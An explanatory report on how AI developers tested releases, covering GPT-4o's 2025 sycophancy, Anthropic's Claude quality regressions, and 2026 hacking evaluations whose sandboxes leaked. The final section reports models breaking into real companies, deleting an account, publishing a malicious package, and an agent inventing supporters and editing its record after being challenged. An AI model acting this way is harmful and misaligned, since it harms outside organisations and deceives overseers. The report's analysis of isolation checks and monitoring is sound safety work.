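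Another weakness of the A/B test was that it relied on users' ratings, as the new reward did. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up by flattering people would therefore tend to do well in the test. A shared blind spot like this can defeat layered checks. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI made its training more complicated faster than it extended its tests.

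### A missing test and an overruled warning

Two things went wrong before the launch. The first was that the release process had no test for sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of that process. Such a test was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, whose own tests later missed drops in Claude's quality, had developed one in 2022. Outsiders can't easily spot a gap like this. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that it can be unclear whether a behaviour in a published specification has a matching test.

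Second, OpenAI overruled a warning. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told them the team found the candidate too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

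Both accounts can be true if that discussion took place outside the formal test reports. OpenAI also concedes that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". If the journalists' sources are right, the people who approved the launch had access to a fairly precise objection.

The positive ratings didn't answer this objection. Evidence counts against an objection only if it would probably have been different had the objection been right. If a flattering model and a truly better model would each win an A/B test 80% of the time, winning the test doesn't show which one the company has. OpenAI's preference for the numbers is still understandable. Lambert estimates that a company in its position checks hundreds of signals before a release, and says odd-feeling models are common and hard to diagnose.

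Adding a sycophancy test fixes the first fault but does little about the second, because the next unmeasured problem will probably be something else, and the only evidence of it may again be a tester's uneasy feeling. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists questions that were still open that July, including who authorised the release and what performance threshold it had to meet. Outsiders can't reconstruct the approval chain without those answers.

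### Three rules for the launch decision

OpenAI hasn't published a formula for combining its results. Three simple rules would have treated the April evidence differently:

| Rule | Likely result in April 2025 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average the signals | Launch | Many good scores can drown out one serious warning |
| Let any check veto | No launch, if "slightly off" counts as a failure | Frequent false alarms, which delay good updates |
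| Require a written answer to every dissent | Probably a delay while someone tests for flattery | Staff time, and the risk of empty answers |

Suppose each check gives a score from −1 to +1 and the scores are averaged. Offline tests give +0.6, the A/B test +0.8, safety +0.5 and the expert testers −0.5, for an average of +0.35. Even if the testers gave −1, the average would still be above +0.2. With hundreds of signals, the testers' score would barely affect the average. Averaging suits measurements that all estimate the same quantity with some random error, but here the testers had noticed something that the other checks didn't measure.

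Letting any failed check veto the release would have given the right result in this case, but it would block more good models as the number of checks grows. If each check wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, four checks will block a good model 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), and a hundred will block it more than 99% of the time. People would soon loosen the thresholds or find reasons to ignore the failures.

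Some failed tests are false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes worse results on two sets of tests that measure whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. Staff read the samples and concluded that much of the decline probably came from how the tests were graded. OpenAI dropped both sets from future cards until it could improve them. Under a strict veto, faulty grading would have delayed the model.

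The third rule requires a named person to write down what the tester observed, what evidence bears on it and why the launch should go ahead anyway. In April 2025, "users liked it" would have looked like a weak written reply to "it flatters users". A better answer would have required a small experiment, such as giving the old and new versions 200 bad business ideas and counting how often each praised them. After the launch, ChatGPT told a user who asked about a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

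A false alarm under this rule takes hours or days of work to resolve, but usually doesn't stop the release. The rule is weaker than a veto, because a manager in a hurry can write a poor answer and launch. Someone outside the product team should therefore decide whether the answer is good enough. It seems best to keep vetoes for a few severe harms that have reliable tests, and to require written answers for everything else, including hunches.

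### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised changes to both its tests and its decisions:

- It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process.
- It would sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to users who opted in.
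- It would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy test appeared that August in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public safety report released with the model. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the main chat model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. This is good evidence of improvement, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the test scores answers in much the same way, the model may have learned to suit the scoring method as well as to behave better.

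The safety sections of two later cards, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), contain no sycophancy score, although OpenAI may still run the test privately. They do include tests for emotional reliance, a related harm, in simulated long conversations. According to a May 2026 comment quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, a new update had reduced sycophancy, but the official release note mentioned only style and quality.

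OpenAI has also broadened its tests. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts to check compliance with the Model Spec, including its rules on personality and tone. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. Some of the rise is unsurprising, because OpenAI revised the Model Spec after training the older models. Guo and Wolfe say these tests complement the ones that inform release decisions, so a poor result doesn't appear to block a release.

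For GPT-5.4, OpenAI tried a method closer to real use. It took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled the results. This can show how often a problem would occur among ordinary users before any of them use the new model, but only if someone has thought of a label for that problem.

OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in less than a week in June 2025 because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, and it announced the reason the same day. But its notes on updates to the default chat model in February, March and May 2026 describe better tone and style without listing any limitations. The notes up to May 2026 don't mention an opt-in alpha test either.

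OpenAI's promise to block launches is the hardest to assess, because a blocked launch might never become public. There is clear evidence of a blocking test in a different area. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced blocking alignment evaluations before it let staff use that model widely, as part of its safeguards for a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

OpenAI has continued to launch chat models despite some worse test results, but it now publishes an explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported slightly worse offline results on emotional reliance for both models, and the company released them while it investigated. OpenAI later reported that the next version, GPT-5.2, did better on that test.

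The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest parallel to the April 2025 update. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9%, a statistically significant change. OpenAI had designed these conversations to be difficult, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. The new model also did better than the version from May. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during its live experiments and went ahead with the update.

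Live experiments are weak evidence about rare harms, as OpenAI had acknowledged in its GPT-5.1 card, where it warned of "wide error bars". Suppose one in 20,000 of the old model's replies is harmful, and the old and new models each write 100,000 replies in the experiment. The old model should produce about five harmful replies. If it produces five and the new one produces ten, the true rate may have doubled. But if the two models were equally safe, ten or more of those 15 harmful replies would still come from the new one about 15% of the time. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring after the launch and to investigate why its offline and live results disagreed. It had promised the same in May, when it released GPT-5.5 Instant.

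## Why Anthropic's tests missed drops in Claude's quality in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong before the GPT-4o release. Anthropic had less warning of the faults that affected its Claude models in August 2025, and of most of the problems with its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. It later published a detailed account of each episode, but outsiders can't check most of the figures.

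### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints about Claude's quality to three faults in this infrastructure, not in the models.

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word). From 5 August, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If one of a user's messages went to a wrong server, their follow-up messages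 were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on its own service by 16 September.

The second fault corrupted Claude's output. To write each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic withdrew the change. Anthropic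 then added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third fault came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next token when running on Google's chips. Some parts of the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove this discrepancy and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

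But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the software used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens, and the bug sometimes made this shortcut return completely wrong ones. This happened only with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The bug could also appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September, then did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported matching problems. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, and replaced the shortcut with an exact method. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by the second or third fault.

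An invalidation rule might have helped here. Every test since December had run with the workaround in place, so removing the workaround should have cancelled those results. But repeating the same tests would have caught the bug only if they happened to use a batch size that triggered it.

### Why benchmarks, spot checks and small releases missed them

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model by hand, and releases the change to a small "canary" group. The company says the benchmarks missed the drop partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a line of code, for example, Claude may see the error message, repair the line and pass the test. The user still has to wait for the repair, and in a conversation there may be no error message to alert Claude to the mistake.

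Spot checks are too small to find rare faults. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, an engineer who tries 20 prompts has an 85% chance of seeing no misrouted request.

A canary release, which tries a change on a small share of traffic first, works best when the change does obvious damage straight away. The routing fault was live for more than three weeks before an unrelated traffic change made it much worse. Misrouted requests still returned answers, so a monitor that counted only errors and delays would have shown nothing unusual. A small share of traffic may also produce different batch sizes from full traffic, which could have hidden the compiler bug, though Anthropic doesn't say that it did.

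Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic restricts when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. This sensible protection kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change.

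### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In 2026, the drops in quality came from the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, describes three changes to that software.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It made the change because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most kept the new default despite notices explaining how to change it. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

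Anthropic's tests seem to have caught one of the three problems behind the Claude Code complaints, the loss of capability at medium effort, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says they missed all three. By Anthropic's account, its tests had found medium effort slightly less capable and much faster, and the company decided the trade was worth it. A larger benchmark could have measured the loss more precisely, but not how much intelligence users would give up for speed.

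The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug made the software clear it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the software from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

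On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code less wordy. The instruction capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

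Withdrawing the instruction was reasonable because the drop appeared in both models and the instruction was easy to remove. One bad result from a broad set of tests can still be a false alarm.

### How the reasoning bug got through

The 26 March bug passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and everyday use by staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, but a typical automated test starts a new session and finishes within minutes.

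Staff also missed the bug when using Claude Code themselves, but for different reasons. Many ran builds meant for testing new features, so much of their experience was evidence about a different deployment identity from the public version's. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version.

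The reviewers may also have lacked context, because the fault arose from the interaction between Claude Code, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's reasoning feature. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty changes with the other relevant code included. The reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but not when using Opus 4.6. A test on one bug that staff already knew about is weak evidence of how often the reviewer would catch such faults in normal use.

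Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that adding reviewers doesn't help if they all share the same blind spot. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. In a blog post named after Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in recently started ones.

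### How small a drop a test can detect

Suppose an agent passes 70% of its test tasks and a new version passes 67%. The company wants 80% power at the 5% level, meaning that the test should catch a real drop of this size 80% of the time and raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number needed per version is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

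where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates and 7.84 comes from the chosen power and level. This gives about 3,750 tasks for each version.

Detecting rare faults takes far more tasks. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and all of those fail, while the rest behave as before, the pass rate falls from 70% to 69.44%. Detecting this drop of 0.56 points takes about 105,000 tasks per version. If the misrouted requests still succeed half as often as normal, the drop is only 0.28 points and detecting it takes about 420,000 tasks per version. These figures also assume that the test tasks pass through the faulty router. If engineers send them straight to a correctly configured server, the test will not reveal the fault, however many tasks it includes.

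Checking the routing directly is much easier. The service records which type of server each request should reach and which one it reached, then raises an alarm when they differ. On 5 August, about eight in every 1,000 requests would have triggered the alarm. This structural check runs on live traffic and requires no judgement of the answers. However, somebody has to write the rule first, and it finds only the fault it describes.

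Some test designs need fewer tasks to detect faults that do show up in scores. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends running both versions on the same tasks and looking only at the tasks where the results differ. If the versions are equally good, about half of those differences should favour each one. If 10% of results differ, detecting a drop from 70% to 67% takes about 870 tasks run on both versions, instead of 3,750 separate tasks for each.

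Kübler and colleagues used this approach on about 20,000 questions and flagged a drop of 0.3 points in one model. The result was borderline because only two of their three statistical tests were significant at the 5% level. When they ran an unchanged model twice, 1.3% of its results changed. Agents that take many steps will probably vary more. If 30% of results differ, the number of tasks needed rises from 870 to about 2,600.

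Testing the affected situation separately can reduce the number of tasks needed even further. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing regression tests, is based on tracking groups of related tasks because an overall average is too coarse. If idle sessions make up 5% of a test set and their pass rate falls from 70% to 40%, the overall rate falls by only 1.5 points. Detecting that drop takes about 15,000 tasks per version, compared with about 40 when testing idle sessions alone. However, it is hard to know in advance that idle sessions need their own group.

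A regression suite of tasks the agent almost always passes is also fairly sensitive to drops in quality. Detecting a fall from 98% to 95% takes fewer than 600 tasks per version, because pass rates near 100% vary less. Anthropic recommends building such suites and adding tasks based on failures that users report. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks. That is enough early on, when changes tend to have large effects, but too few for a mature product.

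### Complaints as evidence

Users see the public version of the product doing their real work, which the tests did not cover. In April 2026, TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* described an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. She found that the agent had begun doing less research before editing code. An automatic check for behaviour such as giving up early or asking for needless permission had gone from finding no violations in early March to finding about ten a day.

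These symptoms fit Anthropic's later account quite well, but they fit Laurenzo's explanation less well. She linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users, and Anthropic replied that the change affected only the display. Her logs came from ordinary work, where tasks and habits also change over time, so they were good evidence that something had got worse for her team but weaker evidence about the cause.

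Other complaints don't reflect a real drop in quality. In a discussion copied on the website frontpage, a developer of another AI product wrote that heavy users always say the model is getting worse, even when every available statistic shows it isn't. Several times, the developer had announced an improvement that hadn't gone live, and users praised it anyway. The anecdote is anonymous, but it helps explain why Anthropic found early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in both 2025 and 2026.

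The same discussion was about a public tracker that ran Claude Code once a day on 50 coding tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. With so few tasks, a daily score had to move by about 14 points before the tracker counted the change as significant. A co-author of SWE-bench, a separate coding benchmark, advised using 300 tasks and averaging the scores from five or ten runs each day.

Complaints become more useful when a company links each one to the configuration that produced the answer. Suppose 0.1% of normal requests and 2% of misrouted ones lead to a complaint. If 0.8% of a million requests were misrouted, users would send about 1,150 complaints instead of the usual 1,000. Staff could easily attribute the increase to a busy week. But if engineers compared complaint rates by server type, they would find a rate 20 times as high on the wrong servers. They could do this without reading any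 conversations, so privacy rules wouldn't prevent it. Comparing rates by software version and session age might also have exposed the reasoning bug.

### Joining tests to live use

The simplest way to link configuration changes to behavioural tests is to rerun a set of known test tasks after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed suite that starts automatically when the model version, the prompt templates or the main documents change. To catch a routing fault, some of those tasks also have to go through the live service as user requests do, and keep running even when nobody has announced a change.

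Krentsel and colleagues suggest widening a new version's exposure in four steps, each of which depends on success in the one before:

1. Replay and simulation. The new version handles recorded or simulated requests. A replay would have triggered the reasoning bug only if it reproduced the idle hour, for example by moving the test clock forward.
2. Shadow running. The new version receives a copy of live traffic, but users never see its answers. An agent's tools need special care here, because a shadow copy of a refund agent could otherwise pay every customer twice.
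3. A canary release to a small group of users.
4. A staged release to everyone else, with automated health checks and a rollback that staff have already tried out.

A soak period keeps the new version at one rollout step long enough for slow faults to appear. A half-hour canary would not have helped catch the reasoning bug, because no session that began on the new version could have been idle for an hour in that time.

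Automatic rollback restores the old version when a measurement crosses a threshold. It works well for clear faults such as crashes, but noisy quality scores can trigger frequent needless rollbacks. With 24 independent hourly checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm a day is 71%. Using a stricter threshold or requiring several bad readings in a row reduces false alarms but slows the response.

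By October 2026, Anthropic used several of these methods for Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) says that new features usually go first to employees, behind a switch that staff can turn off quickly, then to an early public channel, and later to a stable one. A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, gives more detail on the approval and recovery rules. The table combines these accounts with the two postmortems.

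| Method | What Anthropic has reported |
|---|---|
| Test tasks on live systems | Promised in September 2025, to run continuously |
| Replay | Used for the automated code reviewer, which staff test on past faulty changes; no replay of user sessions reported |
| Shadow running | None reported |
| Staged release | Canary groups by 2025; wider use promised in April 2026; two public channels by October |
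| Soak periods | Promised in April 2026 for changes that might reduce intelligence |
| Automatic rollback | None reported; people watch dashboards and switch features off |
| Complaints linked to changes | Better tools for investigating feedback promised in September 2025 |

### Were the 2025 remedies too narrow?

After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on live systems and better tools for investigating complaints. The first two were aimed mainly at faults in the systems that run its models. They may have worked there, since in 2026 the company could immediately confirm that those systems were unaffected. But the reasoning bug and the brevity instruction were in Claude Code, where the tests still didn't cover long idle sessions or enough kinds of coding work. Complaints also remained hard to interpret, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find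 and confirm the cause of the reasoning bug.

Anthropic knew that the lower effort setting reduced quality but misjudged how users would feel about it, so broader testing alone wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

The remedies of April 2026 fit the new faults better. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to have more staff use the exact public version, and to give its automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. Under the October rules, a change to the system prompt or to caching needs one person's approval, which is a modest safeguard given that the reasoning bug had passed several human reviewers.

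The automated reviewers may also share blind spots. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that every AI reviewer Anthropic describes is a Claude model. In paddo's own logs, models from other companies reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of these 51 reviews found a serious bug. The figure is rough because the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the code had also changed between the two reviews, and Claude itself decided which findings were real.

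Anthropic's results since then are encouraging but hard to interpret. Wang reports that from June to September 2026 the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that staff had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If those figures were exactly double and 40%, the number of reversals would still have risen by 20%. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in August in which the team says it made more than 3,000 changes without causing a customer-facing incident or rollback. That record covers only failures that somebody noticed, and the 2025 routing fault went unexplained for weeks.

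Anthropic has since returned to medium effort as a default, this time with a clearer comparison to support it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that, in the company's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matches or beats Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work. An application that never sets the effort level will therefore drop from high to medium when its owner switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, so the owner needs to retest it at medium effort.

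## Cybersecurity tests of 2026 that reached real systems

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack, so that they know what safeguards it needs. A common exercise is capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The company switches off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the model's full ability. Outsiders are then protected mainly by the sandbox, the computing environment in which the exercise runs, which is meant to be sealed. In 2026 several of these sandboxes turned out to be open to the internet, and models attacked real organisations.

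### Four incidents at Anthropic

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, gives the fullest account. Anthropic had told Claude in every prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The seven runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

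| Model | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run, January) | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and took user data; in the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
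| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that let the model into a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model (one run) | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

The Opus 4.7 runs had the most serious impact of the first three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

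### The same testing company at Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. A spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. The Information reported that the model had also altered the other company's internal environment, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed this.

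Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during another of Irregular's tests. One of the companies shared its name with the fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said Gemini stopped each time once it identified the company as real, and that the behaviour wasn't misalignment (Eastern Eye, *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). Google had not announced the intrusions because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is a generous reading, since Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems.

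OpenAI's models also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company didn't give a total number of incidents.

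### Checking that a test environment is isolated

A hacking test is a behavioural test, and it is safe only if a structural check has confirmed that the model can't reach anyone outside. Interpreting the result depends on the same check. One of Irregular's scenarios was meant to test whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Some runs instead reached a real website that lacked common protections, and Irregular concedes that breaking into it reveals little about any model's ability.

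Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says neither company knew the connection was open. The "no internet access" restriction therefore existed only in the prompt. Similarly, the AWS engineer's role allowed more than its owners expected.

The following checks combine the rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) with faults that the incidents exposed:

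- Network routes. The tester blocks every outbound connection except the one to the model, then tries to reach an outside server from each machine in the environment. Trying only from the model's own machine isn't enough, because Anthropic's research model reached the internet through its target machines.
- Credentials. The tester tries every key and password that the model could find, including any planted for the exercise, to see what each one opens. Mythos 5 found credentials inside its task that gave it access to the real internet. The keys for using the model itself should stay outside the environment.
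- Reachable addresses. The tester compares the names and addresses in the scenario with real ones. Irregular normally does this when it invents a company, but in this case it missed a little-known website.
- A stop condition. The model needs a working way to give up, and the operators need a way to end the run without its cooperation. The Opus 4.6 version tried to abort when it could no longer reach its target, but the command failed. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

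The tester should also confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent with no permitted route to the flag is more likely to look for a forbidden one. Anthropic replayed the research model's run, this time allowing the model to end a broken task. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

These checks have to continue while the test runs. The research model's target was set to shut down after 24 hours and did so mid-task. A careful inspector could have predicted the shutdown, but not that the Opus 4.6 version would cut off its own target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. Irregular also runs thousands of simulations with varying settings, often within 48 to 72 hours, and new websites appear constantly, so a check made one day may not describe the environment the next.

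A small program outside the model's control could check every few minutes that the target still responds and that an outside server is still unreachable, and end the run if either check failed. With a ten-minute interval, the program would detect an open connection within about ten minutes. A check made only at the start could miss it for the whole 34 hours. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck recommends blocking outbound connections by default and logging every attempt.

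Such a program can try only the routes its authors know about. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That environment would probably have passed a check of the known routes. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model try to escape beforehand, without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

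### The British case, where internet access was deliberate

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

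In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm as a result.

A check for unintended internet access would not have caught this problem, because the access was intended. No control limited how the agents could use the connection. AISI had named the networks the agents could attack but hadn't told them what they were allowed to do on the open internet, which OpenAI (2026) says may have contributed to the incident.

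### Faulty set-up or reckless models?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend). Anthropic had good reason for this view, since it had given Claude false information about the internet and no list of permitted targets, and two of the models had lost the machines they were supposed to attack. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents.

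By September, however, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly concluded that the system was real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted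 outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without them. It abandoned its original route only when a message explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. A notice on that system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Clear limits in the original prompt would probably have helped, though perhaps not throughout a run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its permitted targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if it came three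 turns earlier.

When Anthropic replayed the point where the research model had decided to stop, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome, which Anthropic had found somewhat reassuring in July, may therefore have been lucky.

In the British case, Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in an environment designed to be online, which suggests that the false statement about the internet was not the only cause. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted bounds, but the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

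Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions in the four incidents, though it examined the Opus 4.6 run less thoroughly than the others. This finding doesn't extend to the British case, where the agent edited its activity after the challenge. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as private (27% versus 13%), which suggests that the expected reader affected its answers. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, and METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

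The approval of Mythos 5 resembles OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o. Anthropic trained two versions, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. None of its tests before release had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real.

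### Detection and changes

Anthropic began searching its transcripts for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. The first search missed a set of transcripts, so the January incident wasn't found until about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

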